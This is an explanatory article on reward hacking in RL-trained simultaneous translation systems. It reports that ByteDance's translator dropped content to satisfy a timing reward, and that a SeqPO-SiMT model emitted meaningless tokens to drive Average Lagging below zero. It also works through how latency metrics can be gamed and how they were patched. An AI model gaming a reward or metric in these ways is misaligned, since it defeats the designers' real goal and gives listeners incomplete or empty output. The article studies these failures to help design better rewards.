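# Rewards that are easier or faster than the real goal: how trained models exploit them at the cost of quality

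## What does it mean for a reward to be easier or faster than the real goal?

A live translation system speaks its translation while the person is still talking. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025), by a ByteDance team led by Shanbo Cheng, describes training such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the system's translations and training made high-scoring kinds of translation more frequent. One of the scores rewarded spoken translations that did not run over time. When the team trained on that score alone, the system learned to finish on time by leaving out part of what the speaker had said. The team wanted listeners to get the whole message soon enough to follow it, but the program computed this score from two durations, which could measure only the timing.

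The same thing can happen wherever designers reward something that stands in for what they want. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that takes in a situation and gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the situation is the text or audio so far, and the action is the next piece of output or the whole answer. The *reward* is a number for how well the action did. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns to heat the room when it is cold. The reward nearly matches the goal in that example, but not in translation, where the *true objective* is a faithful translation that arrives in time to be useful. No program computes that, so training raises a *proxy reward* instead.

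*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy meets this condition only when one of the two rewards is constant or in trivial cases, such as when the proxy is the true reward in different units. Nearly every proxy can therefore be hacked, so that possibility alone is no argument against a particular one.

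Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that is easier to use. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the true reward over some ordinary range of behaviour. They define that range with a "base policy" and require the proxy and the true reward to correlate across the situations and actions it produces. Hacking has occurred when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is short total commute time and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes, but training the cars to increase average speed broke that correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy. The translator's timing score probably failed in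 a similar way. Among ordinary translations, running over time is often a sign of padding, so the score was a reasonable choice until training moved the system outside that range.

Lambert points out that a model that over-optimises a proxy gets better at the proxy, even on new examples. This makes hacking different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The problem is what the score measures, so more data scored the same way will not fix it.

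### From a score to a change of behaviour

Most of the systems in this literature learn by a *policy-gradient* method. The policy produces an output and a scorer gives it a number. The training program then works out which small change to each of the network's parameters would make that same output more probable. If the output did better than expected, the program changes the parameters in that direction, and if it did worse, in the opposite direction. Lambert writes the update as

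$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction that raises this probability, and $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the action was. The score affects the model only through $\Psi$, which doesn't record why the score was high, so a translation that scored well by dropping a clause is reinforced as strongly as a good translation with the same score.

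In practice $\Psi$ is usually an *advantage*, which says how much better an output did than some comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, takes the comparison from a group of outputs for the same input. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

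Suppose a translator produces four translations of one speech and the scorer gives them 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Training makes the 0.9 translation more likely and the other three less likely, especially the 0.1 translation. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives advantages of +1.44, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.87. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no training signal, and the formula in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

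This calculation removes the scale of the scores. A group that scored 0.59, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.51 would produce exactly the same four advantages, although its translations were almost equally good. Lambert treats this as a known bias, and a variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for that reason. The calculation also gives every word in an output the same advantage when the reward comes once, at the end, so a translation that renders the opening well and skips the ending gets the same advantage for both parts. ByteDance's translator used an older relative of GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the expected reward and measures each output against that prediction.

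Designers usually add a brake. Before reinforcement learning, the model has normally gone through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is training on example outputs, and a frozen copy from that stage serves as the reference. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL term is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. Each time an output appears, it contributes 6.9 to the average if its probability has risen from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and 1.6 if it has risen from one in ten to one in two. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and Lambert reports that many projects that train models to reason now omit the penalty.

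Lambert also derives the best policy under this objective. It multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two outputs were equally likely under the reference model, the one that scores 0.2 higher becomes about seven times as likely as the other. The penalty therefore works well against outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce, such as strings of nonsense, but much less well against shortcuts that the reference model already takes occasionally. Skipping a phrase is plausibly one of these shortcuts. Cheng's team still observed reward hacking with a KL penalty whose strength adjusted automatically during training.

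### Cheaper, sooner, easier

People call a reward "easy" or "fast" because it takes less compute to measure than the goal, because it arrives earlier, or because the policy can raise it with less effort. A reward can have one of these properties without the others, and they cause different problems.

Developers train models on proxy rewards because measuring the real goal costs too much. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a live translator for up to 700 steps, drawing 16 translations for each of 32 stretches of speech at every step. No panel of interpreters could judge the resulting total of up to 358,000 translations, so the researchers used an automatic scorer. Such a scorer is cheap to run but not easy to satisfy, because the model still has to translate reasonably well to score highly.

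*DeepSeekMath* tested scoring a mathematical solution once, at the end, and scoring it after each step of reasoning, so that some of the reward arrives sooner. With step scores, the advantage of a word is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that finish at or after it, which helps training credit the parts of the solution that earned the reward. In some forms of reinforcement learning, an early reward also counts for more because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. Lambert notes that training from human feedback usually sets the factor to 1, in which case an early reward gets no extra weight.

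One reward is easier to raise than another if a smaller change in behaviour raises it. Ouyang and colleagues describe this problem with delay scores, which a model can improve simply by translating earlier, whether or not the translation is right. To improve a quality score, the model has to get better at understanding speech and translating it. When a reward adds several scores together, the *easy term* is the one the model can raise with the least change in behaviour.

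One reward in ByteDance's system has some of these properties but not others. This lagging reward penalises the average number of pieces of audio that pass before the system speaks. A program can compute it by counting, which takes little computation. It evaluates the whole passage, so it comes later than the step-by-step rewards, yet Cheng's team found it easier to optimise than translation quality. They also found that the step-by-step rewards were in general easier to optimise than the whole-passage ones, so rewards that come early are often easy to optimise too, though neither property implies the other.

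In translation, *latency* means how far the translation trails behind the speaker, not how long the reward takes to arrive. *SeqPO-SiMT* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lets a text translator work through a whole sentence, then scores quality and latency together. A *speed reward*, meaning a reward for short delay, short duration or short output, may therefore arrive late, but it is still risky because it is easy to raise.

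### Waiting or speaking

Professionals call the task *simultaneous translation* or simultaneous interpretation. Speech reaches the system in chunks of fixed length, which is 1.12 seconds in the training data of Ouyang and colleagues. At each chunk, the policy has all the audio and its own translation so far, and it can produce any number of words, or none if it chooses to wait. Each word counts as having the delay of the chunk at which it appeared. The policy therefore decides when to speak and what to say together, and the same training adjusts both decisions.

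Waiting helps because languages put information in different places. A German speaker may say *Der Ausschuss hat den Vorschlag nach langer Debatte abgelehnt*, literally "the committee has the proposal after long debate rejected". English needs the verb right after "the committee", but the German speaker says it last, and it could just as well have been *angenommen*, "accepted". The translation of a single word can also depend on what comes later. In "the bank collapsed after three days of rain", the German for "bank" is *Ufer*, the bank of a river, but it would be *Bank* if the sentence ended in "withdrawals".

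At such a point the system can wait, guess and sometimes be wrong, or say something noncommittal, which keeps the measured delay short but gives the listener no information. Some commercial systems make this choice easier by putting out a provisional translation and revising it as more speech comes in, but a spoken translation can't be revised once the listener has heard it. Some concern for speed is also part of the real goal, because a listener who hears a sentence ten seconds late has lost touch with the speaker.

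### What the quality scores measure

Designers need a *quality reward* to balance speed, but all the available scores measure quality imperfectly. BLEU, the oldest of those in common use, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. A correct paraphrase adds little to the score, and omitting "not" lowers it about as much as omitting any other word.

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give a translation. They handle paraphrase much better. However, they don't measure when the listener hears the words, and they only score texts that have already been paired, usually sentence by sentence, so a sentence the translator skipped has no translation to score. Ouyang and colleagues had to add a rule that gives a missing sentence −25, the lowest score on their MetricX scale.

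The measure closest to the true objective requires human judges. In *Towards Achieving Human Parity* (2024), the technical report on the previous version of ByteDance's system, Cheng, Huang and colleagues proposed the *Valid Information Proportion* (VIP), the share of a speaker's meaningful fragments that human judges find correctly conveyed. Omitting a fragment therefore lowers the score. VIP ignores delay and the sound of the voice, and it is far too slow and expensive to score every output in training. For spoken output, Cheng's team extended it to SVIP, in which judges also rate delay, pace, pronunciation and fluency from 1 to 5. A delay of ten seconds or more gets a 1, and a fragment with a single 1 earns no credit, however accurate the words are.

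Automatic scores and human judges can disagree about which of two systems is better. Cheng's team compared an English-to-Chinese translator trained only on step-by-step rewards with one trained only on whole-passage rewards for quality and lag. The whole-passage version scored higher on BLEURT (58.35 against 57.08) and COMET (85.70 against 85.47). But it scored lower on VIP, the human judges' measure of how much of what the speaker said was conveyed (72% against 76%). Someone choosing by BLEURT and COMET alone would therefore have picked the system that conveyed less. The differences are small, though, and a single comparison could partly reflect chance.

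## What happened when a speech translator was rewarded for finishing on time?

If a spoken translation takes longer to say than the original, the delay adds up. If each translated sentence lasts two seconds longer than the original and the speaker doesn't pause, the translator is 20 seconds late after ten sentences and more than three minutes late after a hundred. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, found this pattern when they played English conference talks of about ten minutes to the released version of ByteDance's translator and to SeamlessStreaming, Meta's open-source system. The Japanese translation of a sentence usually lasted up to three seconds longer than the English, and by the end of a talk the Japanese could be more than 200 seconds behind. The Chinese translation was usually 0.5 to 2.5 seconds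 shorter than the English, and ByteDance's system kept up in that language.

ByteDance therefore had a good reason to discourage translations that run over. Its solution was the *time compliance reward*, one of five scores that *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* defines for each chunk of speech. The other four reward waiting when the reference translation waits, speaking when it speaks, translating well and keeping to the output format. The time compliance reward is

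$$r^{c}_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{Time}_{y_t}}{\mathrm{Time}_{y^*_t}} - 1\right),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

Here $t$ numbers the chunks of incoming audio, $y_t$ is the system's output for chunk $t$, $y^*_t$ is the reference translation for that chunk, and $\mathrm{Time}$ is how long each of these takes to say. The ratio minus 1 is the overrun, as a fraction of the target duration. The $\max$ turns any negative overrun into zero. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the overrun grows, while the $c$ in $r^c_t$ is only a label. The $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps the reward between −1 and 1, and it reaches −1 when the overrun is $2c$. Cheng's team does not give the value of $c$, so the last column below uses an example value of 0.5.

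| Translated speech | Time ratio | Overrun after the max | Reward | Reward if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too long | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.2/c, but at least −1 | 0.6 |
| Exactly on time | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 35% too short | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three translations all earn the maximum because the formula penalises only overruns. The time reward therefore does nothing to discourage silence, although in the complete system a silent translator would lose the rewards for speaking and for quality.

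Other researchers work on dubbing, where the translated speech has to fit the picture, and they penalise speech that is too short as well as too long. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that grows exponentially with each second too long and linearly with each second too short. For a line that should last two seconds, the penalty is 0.49 if the translation is 20% too long, 0.70 if it is 35% too short and 2 if it is silent. *DuraS2ST* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its duration reward on the absolute difference, so speech that is 35% too short scores the same as speech that is 35% too long. Neither formula measures meaning, and a model could satisfy both by filling the time with pauses or padding.

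Cheng's team describes the target duration in two ways. The reward's definition and formula use the duration of the reference translation, but the account of the experiment uses the duration of the source audio. The difference matters most for English to Chinese, since Chinese usually takes less time to say. A Chinese translation that is longer than the reference translation but shorter than the English original would lose reward under the formula, yet earn the maximum if the source set the target. The target is probably the reference translation, because the formula is the more precise statement. Under either reading, speech that is too short loses no reward.

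### The three versions

The experiment compared three versions of the translator on ByteDance's in-house data. The first had only supervised fine-tuning. The team trained the second with the time reward alone and, according to its report, the third with both the time reward and the quality reward, which measures how close each piece of translation is to the reference. The token counts below are in thousands (a token is a word or part of a word), and the percentages show the change from the fine-tuned model.

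| Direction | Training | Tokens (thousands) | Seconds of speech | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | SFT only | 113 | 9,340 | 56.36 |
| Chinese to English | Time reward | 97 (−14%) | 6,350 (−32%) | 48.31 |
| Chinese to English | Time and quality rewards | 114 (+1%) | 8,010 (−14%) | 55.60 |
| English to Chinese | SFT only | 23 | 2,080 | 58.00 |
| English to Chinese | Time reward | 21 (−9%) | 1,330 (−36%) | 46.43 |
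| English to Chinese | Time and quality rewards | 24 (+4%) | 1,760 (−15%) | 58.07 |

With the time reward alone, the translator produced about a third less speech and fewer tokens than the fine-tuned model, and its BLEURT score fell by 8.05 points for translation into English and 11.57 for translation into Chinese. Cheng's team attributed this drop to omitted content. The team does not report the target durations, so readers can't tell how far the fine-tuned model overran them or how far the new one fell short.

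A drop of 8 to 12 BLEURT points seems large, judging by ByteDance's comparison with other systems. On a Chinese-to-English test of separate sentences, the written translations from SeamlessStreaming and an unnamed commercial system scored 55.8 and 55.9, about nine points below ByteDance's 64.9. On a different test with longer speeches, human judges found that these two systems correctly conveyed 22.0% and 53.2% of the meaningful fragments, compared with 79.5% for ByteDance's. This is only a rough guide because the two tests used different material.

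Professional interpreters leave things out on purpose, so omission is not always a fault. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. The humans were more likely to preserve the speaker's broader message by omitting selectively and restructuring, while even the best machines were more prone to distort the meaning. Ding also describes an earlier comparison on English-to-Greek speeches, in which an interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and a text translation system made 28. The rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 per thousand words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the system. Interpreters choose what to omit by its importance, but the time reward gives equal credit for dropping a filler phrase or the main verb if both save the same time.

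Some of the drop in BLEURT could therefore be a penalty for sensible condensing. In *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, Wein and colleagues (2024) found that automatic scores are often low for interpreting that human raters consider good, and identified summarising as one likely cause. Ding reports that in Wein and colleagues' tests, MetricX gave lower scores the more an output condensed the original. They did not test BLEURT, but it is the same kind of scorer. Condensing is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the version with both rewards also shortened its speech and lost less than a point.

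### Why the token count does not explain the whole loss

Cheng's team puts the fall in tokens at about 15%. The table shows a similar fall for Chinese to English, 14%, but only about 9% for English to Chinese. Because the counts are in thousands, the true figure for the latter could be anywhere from 4% to 13%, which is still less than 15%. Yet English to Chinese lost more BLEURT. If the loss depended only on how many tokens were missing, Chinese to English should have lost more.

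One possible reason is that some words matter more than others. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, built a test for translation scorers by adding one error at a time to about a thousand English translations. They classed a missing conjunction as minor, a missing prepositional phrase as major, and a missing subject, main verb, noun or name as critical. Losing 9% of the tokens could therefore do more harm than losing 14% if more of the missing words were names and verbs. Each word dropped from Chinese may also remove more information, since Cui and colleagues describe Chinese as packing more information into a given length than English does.

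The model may have replaced words as well as dropping them. Translating "church" as "building" is a major error on Karpinska's scale, although the word count stays the same. A model rewarded for brevity could choose short, vague words, which would lower BLEURT without lowering the token count.

The speech changed more than the text. The fine-tuned model produced 12.1 tokens per second of English speech and 11.1 per second of Chinese speech. After training on the time reward alone, these figures rose to 15.3 and 15.8, increases of 26% and 43%. The model must have spoken faster, paused less or chosen words that take less time to say. The change was greater in Chinese, where BLEURT fell further.

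Cheng's team does not state whether it scored the written translation or a transcript of the audio in this experiment. If it scored a transcript, fast speech could lower BLEURT, since a speech recogniser makes more mistakes when words run together. Deng and colleagues scored each system's written translation and a transcript of its speech separately, and found that the two scores can differ widely. One model, Kimi-Audio, got a BLEU score of 27.65 for its written Chinese and 19.13 for its spoken Chinese.

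People say two or three English words a second, which would normally take fewer than 12 tokens. The count may include formatting marks or other output that the listener never hears. If that part stayed the same while the translation got shorter, the translations lost more than 14% and 9% of their words.

The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Cheng's team published no translations from the model trained on the time reward alone, no human ratings of it, and no measurement of its speaking rate apart from these totals. The token count and BLEURT score both fell, which makes omission very likely but does not show what the model left out.

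### What the quality reward restored

With the quality reward added, BLEURT returned almost to the fine-tuned model's level, ending 0.76 points below it for translation into English and 0.07 above it for translation into Chinese. The token counts recovered completely, but the speech remained 14% shorter in English and 15% shorter in Chinese because the model produced more tokens per second (14.2 in English and 13.6 in Chinese).

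*Dub-S2ST* (2025) describes a dubbing system that takes the desired duration as an input and can shorten a translation without losing content. For a sentence meaning "none of this happened", it produced "nothing took place" at 80% of the normal duration, "nothing of that took place" at 100% and "nothing of all that took place" at 120%. For another sentence, it used the same eleven words at 80% and 100%, so it saved time by speaking faster or pausing less.

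Shortening by rewording is riskier. Cui and colleagues' training changed "Do you still remember what the Spirit King told you?" to "Do you remember what the Spirit King said?", which takes 17% less time and loses almost no meaning. It also changed "Maybe you and I can try to be a pair of lovers" to "Maybe you and I can be that lovebird", which is 20% shorter but no longer makes sense. In their Chinese-to-English tests with one of the models, human judges found the duration-trained version more accurate than the fine-tuned one in 23% of comparisons and less accurate in 29%. The researchers consider some loss unavoidable when translating from Chinese into a wordier language.

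A speech translator can improve its timing and translation quality together. Deng and colleagues rewarded both in a dubbing system that plans its wording before generating speech. In Chinese-to-English translation, reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score from 24.88 to 27.30 and reduced the average duration error from 7.9% to 6.8%. However, the system receives the whole utterance before it starts, which is not possible in live translation.

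ByteDance's translator could shorten its speech somewhat with little loss in BLEURT, but training on the time reward alone shortened it well beyond that point. This happened even though the formula gives no extra reward for being shorter once a translation is on time. A likely reason is that the policy picks its outputs partly at random, so their durations vary. If durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the target, 23% of translations still run over when the average is 15% shorter than the target, but only 4% do when it is 35% shorter. The shorter policy gets more reward, so training continues in that direction until overruns are rare. This would also explain why the model didn't go silent, since shortening the speech further would then add almost no reward.

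The quality reward alone may not have made the difference. The version with both rewards has BLEURT scores of 55.60 and 58.07, the same scores that Cheng's team reports elsewhere for the finished system, which was trained in two stages with several other rewards. That version, the last in the table, may therefore be the finished system rather than one trained on only the time and quality rewards. If so, the rewards for speaking at the right moment or for the whole passage could have helped restore the missing content.

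If the shorter speech came from the finished system, though, there is better evidence that it was still good. On a test of long Chinese speeches, human judges found that the finished system's written English correctly conveyed 79.5% of the meaningful fragments, compared with 75.1% for the fine-tuned model. When the judges also considered delay and speech quality, the figures were 67.8% and 66.6%.

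Without those human ratings, the recovery in BLEURT would be weaker evidence, because an automatic quality score is a proxy too. Ouyang and colleagues used MetricX to reward their live translator. In every language they tested, it had the best balance of quality and delay when quality was measured by three neural scorers, but not when it was measured by BLEU. They took this as a possible sign of reward hacking, and a further evaluation with Google's Gemini model supported the concern. Cheng's team does not say which scorer it used as the quality reward. If it was BLEURT or something similar, the scores of 55.60 and 58.07 could overstate how good the translations were.

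The experiment was also small, at least for English to Chinese, where the fine-tuned model produced about 35 minutes of speech, compared with 2.6 hours for Chinese to English. The team reports one result for each version and no repeated runs, so the differences of 0.76 and 0.07 points could easily be chance. The drops of 8 and 12 points with the time reward alone are much less likely to be chance, since they occurred in both directions along with a loss of about a third of the speech.

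## How can a delay score improve while the translation gets worse?

ByteDance's translator raised its time reward by leaving out content. Most researchers in live translation score latency, or *lag*, instead of duration. A model can shorten its measured lag by adding words, including meaningless ones. The most widely used lag formula can give a negative number, as if the translator were ahead of the speaker.

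### Early rewards for speed

Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014), in *Don’t Until the Final Verb Wait*, trained a German-to-English system to choose an action after each German word. It could wait, translate what it had read so far, or translate with a guess at the next word or the sentence's final verb. Their reward combines speed and quality in one score:

$$Q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BLEU}(y_t, r) + T \cdot \mathrm{BLEU}(y_T, r)$$

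Here $T$ is the number of words in the German sentence, $y_t$ is the English translation after German word $t$, and $r$ is the reference translation. The first part averages the quality of the partial translations, so a correct word adds more the earlier it appears. Early words that don't match the reference add nothing. The system also couldn't remove words it had already produced, so a wrong guess stayed in the translation. Grissom's team still thought the average favoured speed too much, and multiplied the final BLEU score by $T$ to compensate. In a ten-word sentence, the finished translation therefore counts ten times as much as the average of the partial ones.

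Gu, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation*, gave delay its own terms and added them to a BLEU reward. One term uses *Average Proportion*, the share of the source sentence that the system has read when it writes a word, averaged over all the words it writes. The other uses *Consecutive Wait*, the number of source words it reads in a row without writing anything. The delay reward at step $t$ is

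$$r^D_t = \alpha\,[\mathrm{sgn}(c_t - c^*) + 1] + \beta\,\max(0,\ d_t - d^*)$$

where $c_t$ is the current Consecutive Wait and $d_t$ is the Average Proportion, which enters only at the end of the sentence. The starred values are targets, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative or zero, so both terms are penalties. The sign function $\mathrm{sgn}$ gives −1 for a negative number, which makes the first bracket zero when the wait is below its target. The second term is also zero below its target. Once the system is fast enough, going faster earns nothing more.

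Gu's team tried targets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for Average Proportion and 2, 5 and 8 words for Consecutive Wait, one at a time. During training, BLEU rose while the delay moved close to its target, but lower targets led to lower BLEU. Policies trained for short delays sometimes wrote too soon. In one German sentence, the policy stopped waiting for the final verb *gedeckt* ("covered") and wrote "being paid".

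The policy in this system could only accept or postpone words proposed by a separate translation model, which Gu's team did not change during training. The policy could therefore learn bad timing but had little ability to learn to add filler. In newer systems, where one model chooses both the words and when to output them, training on a lag score can change the words too.

### How Average Lagging works

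Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, pointed out problems with both of Gu's measures. Consecutive Wait records the length of each pause but not how far behind the system has fallen. Average Proportion depends on sentence length: a translator that is always one word behind scores 0.75 on a two-word sentence and close to 0.5 on a very long one. They proposed *Average Lagging* (AL), which compares the system with an ideal translator that keeps perfect pace with the speaker:

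$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\left(g(t) - \frac{t-1}{r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{|y|}{|x|}$$

The source sentence $x$ has $|x|$ words and the translation $y$ has $|y|$ words. When the system writes word $t$ of the translation, it has read $g(t)$ source words. The ideal translator writes $r$ words for every source word, so it would have written word $t$ after $(t-1)/r$ source words. The lag of word $t$ is therefore $g(t) - (t-1)/r$. The sum stops at $\tau$, the first word the system writes after reading the whole source, because the system can then write the rest without waiting for more input.

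With a ten-word source and a ten-word reference, a policy that doesn't game the delay score might wait for three source words and then write one word for each new word it reads. It writes its first word after three source words, when the ideal is zero, and its second after four, when the ideal is one. This continues until its eighth word, which it writes after all ten source words, when the ideal is seven. Each of these eight words is three source words behind the ideal, so AL is 3.

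When Ma, Dousti and colleagues (2020) adapted AL to speech in *SimulEval*, a toolkit for testing live translators, they found a loophole. A speech model can mistake a long pause for the end of the sentence and stop translating. The formula uses the length of the system's own output, $|y|$, so a short output makes the ideal translator slower and the system's measured lag smaller. Suppose the honest policy stops after five words. The ideal translator now writes one word for every two source words, so the five lags are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and their average is 1. Dropping half the sentence has improved the score from 3 to 1. They replaced $|y|$ with the length of the reference, $|y^*|$, which makes all five lags 3 again.

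Their fix left AL open to the opposite trick. Suppose a policy reads three words, writes 20 meaningless tokens, reads the other seven words and writes one more token. The ideal pace is now fixed at one token per source word. The policy writes its twentieth token after three source words, when the ideal is 19, so that token has a lag of −16. The values of $g(t)$ add up to 70 over the 21 tokens, and the ideal values add up to 210:

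$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{70 - 210}{21} \approx -6.7$$

Every two extra junk tokens lower the score by about one more word, without limit.

Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, proposed *Length-Adaptive Average Lagging* (LAAL), which uses whichever is longer, the output or the reference:

$$r = \frac{\max(|y|,\ |y^*|)}{|x|}$$

Under LAAL, the ideal translator also writes 21 tokens over the ten source words, and the ideal values add up to 100 instead of 210. The junk policy scores $(70 - 100)/21$, or about −1.4, which is still better than the honest policy's 3. It can't get below −2, however many junk tokens it adds after the third word. LAAL therefore limits the exploit but doesn't prevent it, because it corrects for the number of tokens but not their timing, and a burst of early tokens still beats an ideal translator that spreads its tokens evenly.

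The AL loophole also benefits systems that weren't built to exploit it. Papi's team gives a real English-to-Spanish example in which the speech lasts 5 seconds and the reference has 14 words, or 357 milliseconds per word. The reference begins *Primero* ("first"), while the system wrote *En primer lugar* ("in the first place"). This is correct but two words longer, so the formula compares each following word with an ideal time that is two words, or 714 milliseconds, too late. The word *es* was given a lag of 49 milliseconds instead of 763. For the whole sentence, AL was 198 milliseconds and LAAL was 707. When the researchers matched the words by hand, they got 846.

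This was common in the tested system. At its fastest setting, its translations were on average 1.57 words longer than the references, and its lag was 735 milliseconds by AL but 1,018 by LAAL. An older system's translations were too short, and its two scores were almost the same. Comparing the two systems by AL would have overstated the newer one's speed advantage.

### A warning from 2019

In *Thinking Slow about Latency Evaluation for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, Cherry and Foster (2019) had already explained how a system could exploit AL without writing extra words. In AL, time passes only when the system reads. The paper compares two systems that each translate a five-word sentence into five words. The first reads four words, writes one, reads the last word and writes the other four, for an AL of 4. The second reads four words, writes four, then reads the last word and writes its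 fifth, for an AL of 2.2. The systems differ only in when they read the last word. Cherry and Foster warned that systems with flexible timing might come to exploit this.

Their alternative, *Differentiable Average Lagging* (DAL), counts each written word as taking time. As a result, a system that has fallen behind can't catch up by writing in a burst, and the score can't go below zero. The table applies each formula to the ten-word example.

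| Policy | AL with output length | AL with reference length | LAAL | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, three words behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Same, but stops after five words | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 junk tokens after three words, one at the end | −1.4 | −6.7 | −1.4 | 3 |

DAL gives the junk policy and the honest one the same score. If the junk began after the first source word instead of the third, its DAL would be 1, which is better than the honest policy's. No formula in the table scores the honest translation better than either bad one, because they all measure when words appear, not what they mean. A designer who uses any of them as a reward must rely on another term to protect the content.

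### What happened when a model trained on Average Lagging

Six years after Cherry and Foster's warning, *SeqPO-SiMT* reported a model that learned to exploit AL. The researchers started from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 examples of partial translation for each direction between English and Chinese. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, giving it the source text a few words at a time. For each source sentence, the model produced five translations. The team scored their quality with COMET and their delay with AL, and combined the two scores into one reward:

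$$q^i = \frac{\hat q^i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat q)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat q)}, \qquad L^i = \max\left(m,\ \frac{\hat L^i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat L)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat L)}\right), \qquad r^i = \lambda q^i - L^i$$

Here $i$ numbers the five translations, $\hat q^i$ is the COMET score and $\hat L^i$ is the AL. The means and standard deviations are over the group of five. The weight $\lambda$ was 2, so quality counted twice as much as speed. The researchers chose this value by scoring 50 sample translations with different weights and checking the results by hand. The model receives $m$ source words at a time. The $\max$, which the researchers call *truncation*, sets a floor on the latency score so that the model gains nothing by going below it.

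To test the floor, the researchers trained the model with and without it. Without it, AL fell sharply to below zero, while COMET kept falling. When they read the translations, they found many meaningless tokens. According to them, the model can lower AL by writing such tokens every time it receives input, which raises the total reward even though the quality is worse. This is essentially the junk policy from the worked example, but learned through training.

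With the floor, AL fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, while COMET rose and then levelled off. The team interprets this to mean that the model first made the easy gains in speed and then had to improve its translations to raise the reward further. The two training runs are good evidence that the floor prevented the collapse, because it was the only change the team describes, but the runs don't show how often the collapse would happen with other models or settings. The paper presents the results as curves and quotes none of the meaningless output, so readers can't tell whether it consisted of repeated words, punctuation or fluent filler.

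The system's other protections did not prevent the collapse. The training objective included a KL penalty, and quality had a weight of 2. The team describes no change to either in the run without the floor.

### A problem in the printed formula

The team probably used a different formula from the one in the paper. The published formula applies the floor $m$ to a lag that is already normalised, and in a group of five, a normalised score can't be higher than 2. In the paper's example, the model receives three words at a time, so $m$ is 3 and the $\max$ would replace all five latency scores with 3. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change which translation scores best, so speed would have no effect on training. If the model received one word at a time, speed would still affect the reward, but only for translations more than one standard deviation slower than the average.

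That doesn't fit the results, since the lag fell rapidly at the start of training. The team more likely applied the floor to the raw lag and then normalised it:

$$\tilde L^i = \max(m,\ \hat L^i), \qquad L^i = \frac{\tilde L^i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde L)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde L)}$$

In this version, $m$ and the lag are both measured in words, so they can be compared. It also matches the team's description of the floor as a way to stop the model from overfitting to latency. With a floor of 3, the honest policy's AL stays at 3 and the junk policy's rises from −6.7 to 3. The two then tie on speed, so the policy with the higher COMET score gets the higher reward. A floor of 3 is also sensible because a model that translates every three-word piece as soon as it arrives has an AL of about 2, so the reward stops increasing with speed at roughly the point where an honest translator can't get any faster.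 The floor works much like the targets that Gu's team used.

### How good was the finished model?

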